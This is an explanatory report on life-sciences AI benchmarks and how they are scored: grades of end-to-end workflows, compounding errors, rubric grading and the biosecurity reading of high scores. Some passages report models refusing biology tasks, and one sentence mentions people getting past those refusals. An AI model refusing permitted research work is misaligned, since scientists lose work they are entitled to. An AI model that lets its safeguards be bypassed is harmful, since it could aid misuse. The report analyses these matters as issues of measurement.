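# Life-sciences benchmarks for AI on end-to-end workflows, and the biosecurity questions they raise

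## Background: benchmarks, AI agents and dual-use biology

Life-sciences benchmarks for AI test how well AI systems do biological research. Each benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so people can compare results across systems. The first benchmarks in biology consisted mostly of short questions. Since 2025, AI developers and research groups have built tests from larger pieces of work, such as analysing raw data, planning an experiment or finding out why one failed.

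Drug companies use benchmark scores to judge whether an AI system is good enough to help their scientists, while people who work on preventing biological attacks use them to judge whether the same system could help an attacker. Both may look at the same score, but it is far from obvious that one score can serve both purposes.

### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It can describe how to analyse a table of gene measurements, but it cannot open the file. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as web search or a place to run code. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model writes its next command based on that output. This may repeat many times before the agent gives its answer. The software is called the harness, and it also supplies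 the files and instructions for a test.

A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found faults in the test, including grading that rejected "96.12" because the answer key held 96.124991 and further digits. With the test repaired and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from each change.

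Scores also depend on luck, since an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An agent that succeeds on three attempts out of four will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. It will score much higher on a benchmark that counts any success than on one that requires every attempt to succeed.

### Data analysis and wet-lab work

Computational biology is research on existing data, such as DNA sequences or measurements of which genes are active in a tumour, so an agent can do all of it on a computer. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark for data analysis, gave this separation from physical experiments as a reason that agents and tests could develop faster in this field than elsewhere in biology.

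A wet lab is a laboratory where people do physical experiments on biological samples. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* contrasts this work, where progress is slower to check, with mathematics and theoretical physics, where researchers can test an idea rigorously without handling a sample. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as ordinary working material, and warns that benchmarks made from published figures may miss them, because scientists select those figures. Wet-lab work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Most tests of "laboratory" skill in AI examine what a system writes about laboratory work, without having it do physical experiments.

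Mistakes in computational work are easy to miss. *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), from Phylo, the company behind the agent Biomni Lab, describes an agent that returns a clean plot and a confident interpretation after adjusting the data incorrectly. Unlike bad code, which often crashes, a bad analysis can shape months of experiments before anyone notices, and some errors are found only by running the experiment.

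### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, came out in 2024. It was among the first benchmarks to go beyond textbook knowledge and test routine research tasks: finding a fact in a paper, reading a figure, looking something up in a database and spotting the mistake in a lab protocol. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), several of whom built the original, acknowledge its compromises in the paper on its successor, *LABBench2*. The questions were multiple choice, which made marking easy. They included DNA sequences in the text, to suit the models of the time. Figures came as separate images, whereas a working scientist would first have to find them in a paper.

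Leading models soon came close to the maximum score on several parts of LAB-Bench, though its database questions remained hard. On questions about molecular cloning, the routine process of joining pieces of DNA and having cells copy them, the models scored above the human baseline, although Laurent and colleagues repeat an old warning about how far to trust that baseline.

LABBench2 has about 1,900 tasks on similar subjects but gives the system much less help, requiring it to write its own answers instead of choosing from a list. Guessing, which gets a quarter of four-option questions right, almost never works on open questions. The benchmark also adds new material, including patents, clinical trials and research papers' supplementary files, which may be spreadsheets, PDFs or loose figures in no standard arrangement.

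The figure questions show how the extra difficulty works. They come in three versions: the system gets the figure itself, the whole paper, or only the question, in which case it must also find the right paper. Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, which the benchmark's makers run, lists models from early 2026. The best score on figure questions is 66% with the image, 64% with the paper and 43% with neither. For table questions, the corresponding scores are 95%, 88% and 70%. The leading models could read a table well, and lost most of their marks in finding it.

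Other tasks come closer to planning. For the troubleshooting questions, experts took a real protocol, inserted one error that would spoil the result, such as a changed incubation temperature, and described the failure. The system has to name the error. In the 14 cloning tasks, the system has to design the whole procedure, including the materials. A program then simulates the steps to check whether they would produce the right DNA, so any design that works is accepted, which would not be possible with an answer key.

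Laurent and colleagues compared the two benchmarks on the task types they share and found that accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and task type. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping multiple choice, because the questions became harder in several ways at once. Tools also made a large difference, with GPT-5.2 averaging 35% on the leaderboard without them and 61% with them. The best scores on individual parts vary widely, from 36% on cloning to 95% on reading a table supplied as an image.

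Even so, LABBench2 is still mostly a test of separate skills. Its makers acknowledge this and list what it leaves out, including physical lab work, unclear goals and projects that last for weeks. Liu, Ho and colleagues, who present OpenAI's set of 750 research tasks in *LifeSciBench*, argue that isolated questions with clean answers give little insight into research work, because nearly every research decision involves weighing imperfect evidence and justifying a next step. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) similarly argues that a researcher first has to decide whether a pattern in the data is biology or noise, and whether the data can answer the question at all.

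*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from another company with a confusingly similar name, provides some direct evidence for this view. It used 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics labs. Five agents saw everything the lab had known at the time of each decision, but not what it did next. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and the two best met only about 41% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it. A quiz on the same facts would have missed this failure. The sample is small, though, with one attempt at each of the 20 tasks, and the 95% interval for the top score runs from 34% to 48%.

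### Contamination and saturation

Two things can spoil a benchmark over time. The first is contamination, the presence of its tasks or answers in a model's training data. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare it to a student seeing the exam paper early. A model that can solve half the questions in a 100-question benchmark should score 50. If it has memorized the answers to 20 of them from its training data, it gets those 20 plus half of the other 80, and scores 60, with no way to tell from the score alone that the extra ten points don't reflect ability.

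Benchmark developers usually keep questions secret to prevent contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. *GeneBench-Pro*, a computational-biology benchmark, has 129 problems. OpenAI published ten, gave 50 to the independent tester Artificial Analysis and kept the rest. When an outsider tests a company's private model, one side has to trust the other with its questions or its model. Isaac and colleagues' pilot at Google tries to avoid this by running the test inside a sealed computing environment, where Google cannot see the questions and the tester cannot see the model. Anyone can download LABBench2, so contamination may account for part of any later gain on it.

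The second problem is saturation, when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth best and divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. Calling the result $R$, their saturation index is

$$S = e^{-R^2},$$

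which is near 1 when the leaders are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are well apart. Take a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 96% and the fifth best 94%. On their formula the uncertainty is about 7 points, so $R$ is about 0.29 and $S$ about 0.92, which they class as very high saturation. If the fifth model had scored 70%, $S$ would be below 0.01.

By this measure, nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied showed saturation. The ranking of benchmarks is more robust than that count. Their formula deliberately treats a large test as if it were much smaller (400 questions count as 20). When they changed this setting, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, but the order barely changed. They also found that keeping test questions private did not delay saturation. This is plausible, since a private test can still be too easy,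 but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the leading models' scores are both close together and near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores cluster lower down, they call it stagnation. It is hard to tell which applies to LABBench2. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), released with the model that August, reports 82.1% for that model, 81.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 80.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Google used its own set-up, so the jump from the 61% on Edison's leaderboard is not a reliable measure of progress. Still, three companies' models were within two points of each other only months after the benchmark came out. The card doesn't break down the scores by part, so it is impossible to tell whether the remaining 18% consists of hard questions or faulty ones.

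### Dual use and the two readings of a score

Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as much of biology can. For example, skill at working out why an experiment failed helps a team developing a vaccine, and would also help someone trying to cause an outbreak.

Biosafety means preventing accidents. For example, a technician wears gloves and opens a sample inside a ventilated cabinet so that nobody breathes it in. Biosecurity means preventing deliberate misuse, for example by locking the laboratory's freezer and controlling who has a key. The concern about AI models and biology is mainly about biosecurity.

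A high biology score can be read as a sign of usefulness to science or as a warning of misuse. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash contains material relevant to both readings. It lists the LABBench2 result as a selling point, in a table with prices and coding scores. Further down, Google DeepMind assesses whether the model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The assessment relies on the company's own testing, including sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The experts found modest uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could get from the web. The company concluded that the model had reached an early alert threshold but not the critical level above it. It did not cite the LABBench2 score as evidence for or against that conclusion.

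The two readings can also conflict when a model refuses tasks. A June 2026 re-run in *LABBench2*, an entry in the public AI test collection Inspect Evals, tested GPT-5.2 on the 14 cloning tasks. The model solved four, or 29%. But it declined about 40% of the tasks on biosecurity grounds, and the scoring counted each refusal as a failure. It solved about half of the eight or so tasks it attempted. The 29% is a fair measure of usefulness, since a scientist gains nothing from a refusal, but it understates what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Laurent and colleagues had reported the same 29% in the original paper, so refusals may have lowered that figure too.

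Companies already build the distinction into their products. According to the trade publication R&D World, Anthropic offered one set of model weights in two forms. General users got Claude Fable 5.1, which passed flagged life-sciences queries to a different model, Opus 5. Selected US organisations could get Claude Mythos 5.1 through an invitation-only verification programme. A score for one product may not apply to the other.

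The second reading also needs more steps than the first, because a person has to turn the model's help into results. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 experiment in which novices did wet-lab work with AI assistance. They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, which added to the obvious explanation for the lack of uplift, that no chatbot can pass on tacit knowledge in text. Wrong advice is the less permanent obstacle, since 2026 models gave more accurate advice than mid-2025 models in their comparison.

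## What counts as an end-to-end workflow

An end-to-end workflow is a chain of dependent research steps that leads from a starting question or raw data to a usable conclusion. Steps are dependent when a later one uses the result of an earlier one, so an early mistake can spoil what follows. Ten separate questions about one dataset are not a workflow in this sense, however hard they are. A conclusion is usable if a scientist could act on it, for example by choosing which drug candidate to test next.

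Suppose a team wants to know why a cancer drug fails in some patients. They measure which genes are active in each patient's tumour. An analyst discards bad samples, counts the readings for each gene, and compares the patients who responded with those who didn't. The analyst then rules out other explanations, such as a difference between hospitals, and names a likely cause. The team tests that cause in a new experiment and may have to start again.

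### Five grades

Tests of AI systems cover very different amounts of this work. They fall into five grades, which would look like this in the cancer example:

1. A single step. The system gets a finished chart and names the gene that differs most between the groups.
2. A self-contained task with several steps. The system gets a clean table and a question, chooses a comparison, runs it and explains the result.
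3. A complete computational pipeline. The system starts from the raw files and produces every table in the analysis, following methods that the task lays down.
4. Raw data to a scientific conclusion, with no prescribed method. The system gets the raw files and the question, and works out the analysis for itself.
5. Repeated rounds of experiment and revision. The system chooses an experiment, sees the result and uses it to choose the next one.

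Most LABBench2 questions are single steps. The questions in TroubleshootingBench, a test in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), are also single steps, in which the system finds the mistake in a lab protocol but doesn't carry anything out. The 149 tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) cover slightly more of a workflow. The system has to adapt a published protocol as a working scientist did, and the marking covers the later steps that the change affects.

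Grades three and four differ in who chooses the method. Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026), in *BixBench3*, had agents rebuild 20 published studies from raw data, but told them which tools, settings and filters to use, because a program marks the output files against the published ones and would mark down a valid alternative method. They acknowledge that success shows an agent can carry out a given analysis, but not whether it could have decided which analysis was worth doing. The ten pipelines of Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *BioAgent Bench*, also have required steps. By contrast, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *scBench-Long*, prescribed no method for their data on individual cells and marked only the final conclusion. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) introduced a companion test, SpatialBench-Long, for data on where in a tissue each gene is active.

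Grade five is rare. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) is one example, with six research campaigns, two of them in biology. An agent orders measurements in batches over three or four rounds and sees each batch's results before it chooses the next. It can measure at most 11% of the candidates. To pass, it must find enough good candidates and deliver a model that ranks unseen ones well. In five of the six campaigns, software returns measurements that scientists had already published, so the agent can only choose experiments that someone has done before.

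A one-shot test would miss how results change over repeated rounds of physical experiments. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed short DNA strands to bind two proteins, and a wet lab tested about 1,000 candidates in each of three rounds. For one protein, the share of new designs that worked rose from 0% to 26% to 42%. For the other, it fell from 10% to 4% and then rose to 34%, so the project that led after the first round was behind after the third.

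The grades measure how much of the work a task covers, not how hard the task is. The best agent on Autonomous Science Bench passed 72% of trials, while the best on scBench-Long passed 25%, although Autonomous Science Bench tested newer models and the two benchmarks set their pass marks differently.

Grades also apply to individual tasks, so one benchmark may include several grades. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides research into eight stages, from hypothesis to revision, but each of its 98 tasks may cover only one or a few of them. GeneBench-Pro is a borderline case. Its data are simulated and OpenAI describes each problem as self-contained, but Koch and colleagues count 3 to 13 dependent decisions per problem with very little guidance, which is close to grade four.

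| Benchmark | Grade | What the system starts with | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench and LABBench2 | 1, with some 2 | A question, sometimes with a figure, paper or DNA sequence | A short answer, or a full procedure in the cloning tasks |
| TroubleshootingBench | 1 | A lab protocol and a failed result | The mistake and its correction |
| BixBench | 2 | Data files and a question | The result of a short analysis |
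| LabBench (Reilly and colleagues) | 2 | A real project's record up to one decision | The next step |
| BenchBench-Protocol | 2 | A published protocol and a scientist's request | A changed protocol |
| LifeSciBench | Mostly 2 | A question, often with files | One written answer |
| GeneBench-Pro | 2, close to 4 | Simulated data, possibly with errors | One estimate |
| BioAgent Bench | 3 | Data files and a pipeline to run | A final output file |
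| BixBench3 | 3 | A study's raw data and its methods | The study's output files |
| SciWorkBench | Varies, up to 4 | Research data and a scenario | Depends on the stages covered |
| scBench-Long | 4 | Raw or nearly raw data on single cells | A scientific conclusion |
| SpatialBench-Long | 4 | Raw or nearly raw data on tissues | A scientific conclusion |
| Autonomous Science Bench | 5 | A few measurements and a budget for more | Good candidates and a predictive model |

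### Is LifeSciBench end-to-end?

OpenAI writes in the system card that LifeSciBench "takes an end-to-end view" of life scientists' work. But each model gives only one answer to each task, with no chance to ask questions or respond to feedback.

There is a reasonable case for the label. One turn can contain many steps, because a model may search the web and work through the files before it answers. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI's specialised biology model, produced about 34,000 tokens, or word fragments, per task. Liu and colleagues count an average of four reasoning or decision steps per task. In one example, the model gets measurements of gene activity across a slice of cervical cancer. It must group the spots on the slide, work out which cells they contain, compare tumour with other tissue and recommend a treatment. The steps depend on each other, because a mistake about the cells would carry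 through to the recommendation, and the task ends in a conclusion that a doctor could use. The benchmark also covers a wide range of work, from handling evidence to communicating findings.

One argument against calling the benchmark end-to-end is that its range comes from separate tasks, none of which passes its result to the next. About a fifth of the tasks don't require several steps. Even the cancer example starts from already filtered data, and its prompt specifies the number of groups and the statistics to report. An answer needs only 70% of the points to pass, so it can pass even if one step is wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes the tasks as self-contained, in contrast to real research, where scientists gather new evidence and revise their hypotheses.

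The objection that the tasks are single-turn is the weakest, because agents on BixBench3 also get their instructions once and then work for almost seven hours on average. How much of the research happens between the instructions and the answer matters more. Most LifeSciBench tasks are at grade two, because the task writer has already framed the question and gathered much of the evidence. A few, like the cancer task, come close to grade four. None can reach grade five, because the model never sees the result of anything it proposes. The end-to-end label fairly describes the range of work covered, but it misleads readers who take the pass rate as the share of research projects that a model could complete.

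### The arithmetic of dependent steps

The distinction matters because small failure rates add up over a long chain. Suppose a workflow has $n$ steps and needs all of them to be right, and the system gets each one right with probability $p$. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole workflow succeeds is

$$P = p^n.$$

A system that completes each of seven steps 90% of the time completes all seven 48% of the time. At 50% per step, that falls to 0.8%. To have an even chance of completing all seven, the system needs a success rate of about 91% on each step.

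Retries change this a great deal. If the system notices every error and may try each step up to $k$ times, then

$$P = \left[1-(1-p)^k\right]^n.$$

If each step allows three tries, each with a 50% chance of success, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens one time in eight. Each step then succeeds 87.5% of the time, and the chain of seven steps succeeds 39% of the time.

Most of that gain depends on detecting the errors. If the system detects only half of them, it carries the rest into the next step, and the chance of completing seven steps falls from 39% to 5%. The table shows this chance for each case.

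| Success per try | One try | Three tries, half of errors noticed | Three tries, all errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 5% | 39% |
| 70% | 8% | 25% | 83% |
| 90% | 48% | 68% | 99% |

Agents often miss errors they could have caught. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents on general tasks outside biology. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An AI model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, these figures don't measure the share of all errors that agents catch. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar weakness in scientific work, where agents tended to check that their code ran and their files existed, but paid less attention to whether the result made sense.

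The formula also treats each retry as independent, with the same odds of success. But a system that misunderstood the data the first time may well misunderstand it again. Wang and colleagues cite an older coding agent, built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that drop is probably because edits fail more often on harder tasks. Retrying is also harder in a wet lab, where each attempt may use up samples and weeks of work.

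### Why step scores predict whole workflows poorly

Independence means that the chance of getting one step right doesn't depend on how the other steps went. Without that assumption, the step scores only give a range for the share of projects completed. Suppose again that there are seven steps and the system gets each one right in 90% of projects. If it fails every step in the same 10% of projects, it completes the other 90%. If it fails each step in a different 10% of projects, it completes only 30%. The 48% from the formula is one possible result between these limits.

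*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on software tasks by measuring the same steps alone and in chains. For chains of 20 steps, the formula predicted a pass rate of 41% from the separate scores. The models actually passed 74%, excluding two groups of chains, many of which no model could pass. The actual rate was higher partly because a model that passes the early steps of a chain tends to pass the later ones too, and partly because the full chain didn't have to pass every check that the separate steps did. The result is good evidence that the steps aren't independent, but part of the gap is an artefact of how it was measured.

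The accuracy of a prediction made by multiplying step scores also depends on how those scores were obtained. *AgentEval* (2026) traced 63% of failed steps in its test workflows to errors in earlier steps. Multiplying success rates from such runs counts one mistake several times, which makes the prediction too low. Multiplying scores from separate tests makes it too high, because each test starts with clean inputs, while a step in a real workflow starts with whatever the previous step produced.

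An average success rate can also hide a weak step. If steps succeed or fail independently, a workflow with six steps at 97% and one at 20% succeeds only 17% of the time, while a workflow with seven steps at 86% succeeds 35% of the time, even though both average 86% per step. OpenAI uses this point about weak steps to justify a 50% threshold for concern on one of its biological risk tests.

In biology, results don't always get worse with each step. On BixBench3, Koch and colleagues found that agents matched the published results for 30% of the files one step from the raw data, 44% of those two steps away and 24% of those further on. The rise at two steps suggests that an early failure doesn't always ruin later results. But the files at each stage are of different kinds, and some may be easier to match, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of workflow length.

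Good intermediate steps make a correct final answer more likely, but they are far from enough to guarantee one. The most direct evidence comes from scBench-Long, where Diks and colleagues checked the final answer of each run and had AI judges score its intermediate steps. Runs that reached the right conclusion averaged 76% on the steps, and runs that reached the wrong one still averaged 59%. The correlation between step score and success was only 0.29, partly because few runs succeeded. A fairer measure is how often a successful run had a higher step score than a failed one. This happened about 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

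*Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, LatchBio's account of its own benchmark, reports that agents frequently found the right cell populations and signals but then combined them into the wrong biological claim. A test of separate steps can't detect this failure, because whoever wrote the test has already decided which steps to take and how they fit together.

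## Research tasks graded by expert rubrics: LifeSciBench

LifeSciBench, which OpenAI published in June 2026, usually lets the model choose its steps and grades only the written answer. These answers are harder to grade than a single value read from a chart, because two good reviews of the same drug study can differ in wording, order and emphasis, and a bad review can reach the right verdict by luck. OpenAI therefore had scientists write a rubric for every task, listing the criteria a good answer should meet and the points each is worth.

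### How experts wrote and checked the tasks

OpenAI asked practising scientists which kinds of work they do most often and sorted the replies into seven workflows: evidence handling, analysis, design and optimisation, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, translation, and scientific communication. Validation and operations includes finding faults and judging whether a plan is feasible. Translation means working out what laboratory results imply for patients. The tasks also fall into seven domains, including genomics, medicinal chemistry and clinical science. The number of tasks per workflow varies greatly, and only nine of the 750 are in scientific communication.

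The 173 task writers all had a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. They wrote each prompt as a scientist might word it for a knowledgeable colleague, and left it somewhat open-ended so that the model had to judge how much detail to give. They also supplied 1,062 artifacts, such as microscope images, spreadsheets, sequence files and papers. About 53% of the tasks need at least one artifact, and 37 tasks include web links.

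The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, an average of 25 per task. Under Liu and colleagues' writing guidelines, each criterion should cover a single claim, calculation or decision, and a marker should be able to judge it from the answer alone. Accepted tasks each went through at least two rounds of expert review, as well as six automated reviews on average. The reviewers checked the facts and whether the rubric required anything the prompt hadn't requested. Where a task had no directly verifiable answer, at least 90% of the experts had to agree on one.

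A separate group of 453 experts then rated the finished tasks. Nearly all had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years in their fields. Among them, 98.3% agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work, and 96.5% agreed that the tasks rested on suitable evidence. These ratings are high, but they reflect specialists' opinions of the tasks and don't show that higher-scoring answers are more useful. Liu and colleagues disclose that one vendor coordinated both the writers and the validators, so the validators, though independent of the writers, were not independent of the project.

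### From rubric points to a pass

If an answer to task $i$ earns $a_i$ of the $r_i$ points available, its score on that task is

$$s_i = \frac{a_i}{r_i}.$$

LifeSciBench reports two averages of these scores over its $N = 750$ tasks:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge 0.7].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge 0.7]$ equals 1 if the answer earns at least 70% of the points and 0 otherwise. When a model attempts a task several times, the task still counts only once in the average. The normalized score and the pass rate can differ widely. A model that earned 65% of the points on every task would have a normalized score of 0.65 and a pass rate of zero. A model that earned all the points on half the tasks and no points on the rest would have a lower normalized score, 0.5, but a pass rate of 50%.

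The criteria that Liu and colleagues print for the cervical-cancer task total 76 points: 30 for working out which parts of the tissue are tumour, 21 for identifying proteins that a drug could target, and 25 for the treatment recommendation. An answer that earned all 51 points for the first two parts and none for the recommendation would score 67% and fail, which seems right because the prompt asked for a recommendation.

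However, the paper doesn't print the full rubric. Each of the five target proteins has a set of criteria covering how common it is inside and outside the tumour, along with two related statistics. The paper prints this set for only one protein, where it is worth 6 points. If the other four sets are also worth 6 points each, the full rubric totals exactly 100. An answer that earned everything except the recommendation would then score 75% and pass.

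On the same assumption, a flawless answer that covered only the two best targets would score 73 out of 100, barely a pass. The prompt asks for the one or two most promising treatments and for statistics on those targets alone, but the rubric gives points for all five proteins. The reviewers were supposed to remove criteria that went beyond the prompt, but they seem to have left some in here.

Liu and colleagues print one complete rubric for a task that asks whether a mouse study provides enough evidence to support an antibody against Alzheimer's disease. The correct verdict, that it doesn't, is worth 5 of the 72 points, and naming particular weaknesses in the study is worth the other 67. The weighting makes sense because a model could guess a yes-or-no verdict correctly half the time. But an answer that listed every weakness and then endorsed the study would score 93%.

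A pass also doesn't guarantee that the result would work in a laboratory. In one design task, the model plans how to join three pieces of DNA, each of which needs ends that match its neighbour's. This rubric appears to total 100 points, including criteria the paper omits, and an answer can lose as few as 6 points for a wrong end. It could therefore score 94% even if the pieces would not join. The same answer would fail a simulation like the one LABBench2 uses for cloning.

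Rubrics may also favour long answers. The guidelines allow criteria that deduct points, but every criterion printed in the paper adds points. A model that lists every possible weakness may therefore gain points for the correct ones without being penalised for the rest. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a later model, gives length-adjusted scores for another OpenAI test, HealthBench Professional. Liu and colleagues describe no such correction for LifeSciBench.

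### Results for five models

Liu and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3. All could browse the web without restriction.

| Model | Normalized score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind's lead is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the next two models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, is less certain because only 2.1 percentage points separate them. With 750 tasks, a pass rate near 25% has a standard error of about 1.6 points if each model makes one attempt per task. The two models also succeed on different tasks. Gemini had the best score of all five models on 214 tasks, often difficult ones that required an exact sequence or structure. A laboratory with a narrow use could therefore be better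 off with a lower-ranked model.

GPT-Rosalind did best at explaining and judging evidence. OpenAI reports that it passed 57.7% of translation tasks, compared with 36.8% for GPT-5.5. It also passed 71.1% in scientific communication, but that category has only nine tasks, too few to support much of a conclusion. It passed only about 30% of tasks in design and in analysis.

Tasks with files were harder. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with artifacts or links, while GPT-5.5 passed 29.9% and 21.9%. The specialised model's lead over the general one was therefore about 15 points on text-only tasks and 6 on the others. Files may not explain the whole drop, because the two groups contain different tasks. The three versions of LABBench2's figure questions test the effect of files more cleanly. LifeSciBench also gave each model its files through whatever interface OpenAI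 used for that model, so some differences between companies' models may come from the set-up.

GPT-Rosalind did even worse on tasks that required exact answers, passing 14.8% of those that called for a number and 24.0% of those that called for a sequence or chemical structure. OpenAI acknowledges that strict marking may account for part of this, because a small error in calculation or formatting can make an otherwise good answer fail. It still considers the failures meaningful because scientists often need an output they can use directly. GPT-Rosalind improved on GPT-5.5 by only 0.001 on criteria that required a model to generate or construct something, compared with 0.086 on criteria about explaining a mechanism. The extra biology training seems to have improved the model's scientific explanations much more than its ability to construct things correctly.

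Many failed answers were partly right. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind passed fewer than one attempt in five but still earned at least half the points on average. In such an answer, the model might find the relevant evidence but miss a constraint or leave a calculation unfinished. The answer may still be useful to a scientist who can spot the gap, but the correct parts may mislead one who can't.

Every model failed 171 of the tasks (22.8%) on every attempt, and another 93 were each passed by only one model. At least three models passed each of 148 tasks on half or more of their attempts. Liu and colleagues take the unsolved tasks as evidence that the benchmark is far from saturated. Some of the 171 are probably hard, but others may have rubrics that a good answer can't satisfy, and the results don't show how many.

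### GPT-5.5 as the grader

Marking one answer per task from each of the five models takes about 95,000 judgements, which would be slow and expensive for human experts. The paper reports automated scores but doesn't name the grader. Joy Jiao, who leads life-sciences research at OpenAI, identified it as GPT-5.5, one of the five models in the ranking, in an interview with Buntz (2026), *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*.

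A grader can mark a task without being able to solve it. One criterion in the cancer task is that the answer puts the share of tumour spots with a certain protein between 90% and 100%, which a grader can check with little more than careful reading. Marking the Alzheimer's task takes more judgement. One criterion there is that the answer recognises that the experiment favours the drug's effects on one type of brain cell, and different writers could make that point in very different words.

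Even rare grading mistakes matter when an answer is near the pass mark. An answer that meets 18 of 25 equally weighted criteria has a true score of 72%, which is a pass. If the grader misjudges each criterion at random 5% of the time, the expected score falls only slightly, to 69.8%, but the answer fails about 48% of the time. The normalized score is therefore more robust to this kind of error than the pass/fail result.

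Random grading mistakes would affect all the models, but a bias toward certain answers could change the ranking. GPT-5.5 might give higher marks to answers that resemble its own, which would help GPT-5.5 and probably GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further in biology. With 25 equal criteria per task, GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini in the normalized score amounts to one extra criterion in every ten tasks, which a very slight bias could explain. GPT-Rosalind's lead over Gemini amounts to about one and a half criteria on every task, so the bias would have to be much stronger to explain its first place.

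Liu and colleagues describe a check that could help settle the matter. Independent experts marked a sample of the answers with the same rubrics, and the team compared their marks with the automated ones. The paper lists the statistics used, including how often the two sets of marks agreed on a pass, but does not report their values. The results would also need to be split by model to reveal favouritism, because a grader could agree with experts most of the time and still make its few errors in one company's favour. Having a model from another company mark the same answers would be a cheap additional test.

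The choice of tasks can also bias a ranking. OpenAI disclosed that, for a separate set of Olympiad and research questions, it had discarded some tasks that its own models got right, which probably made the test harder for them than for their rivals. Liu and colleagues don't say whether any model's performance influenced which tasks they kept for LifeSciBench, and they don't name the system that produced the automated reviews. If it was an OpenAI model, the writers may have reworded their tasks until that model understood them well. Liu and colleagues disclose the general conflict of interest and ask readers to bear it in mind.

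### Missing models and human scores

The June ranking has no Claude models, and the paper gives no reason. In the GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI says it left out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refuse most of the questions. *UBio ARCK*, another life-sciences benchmark, leaves out Claude models for a similar reason. Refusals may also explain the June gap, although OpenAI's statement concerns later models. OpenAI's announcement also gives no LifeSciBench scores for Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash and doesn't explain why. Its LifeSciBench results therefore compare OpenAI models only with each other.

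Refusals could also affect the comparison between OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to, and relies mainly on restricting who can use it instead. Some of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's lead may therefore come from answering questions that GPT-5.5 declined. Liu and colleagues don't report how often each model refused, so we can't separate this effect from greater skill.

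The results include no human baseline either, so readers can't tell whether a working scientist would beat the 36.1% pass rate. The cancer task suggests that a specialist with the same files and an hour might write a sound answer and still miss the 70% bar, because the rubric's author had other details in mind. Scores from scientists who had not seen the rubrics would show how much of the shortfall comes from the models and how much from the grading.

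The single-turn format makes this problem worse. A colleague given one of these open-ended prompts would often ask what the answer was for, but the model has to guess which details the rubric contains. Liu and colleagues accept that real use nearly always involves several turns, but they chose one because it isolates performance on a self-contained task and is standard in benchmarks.

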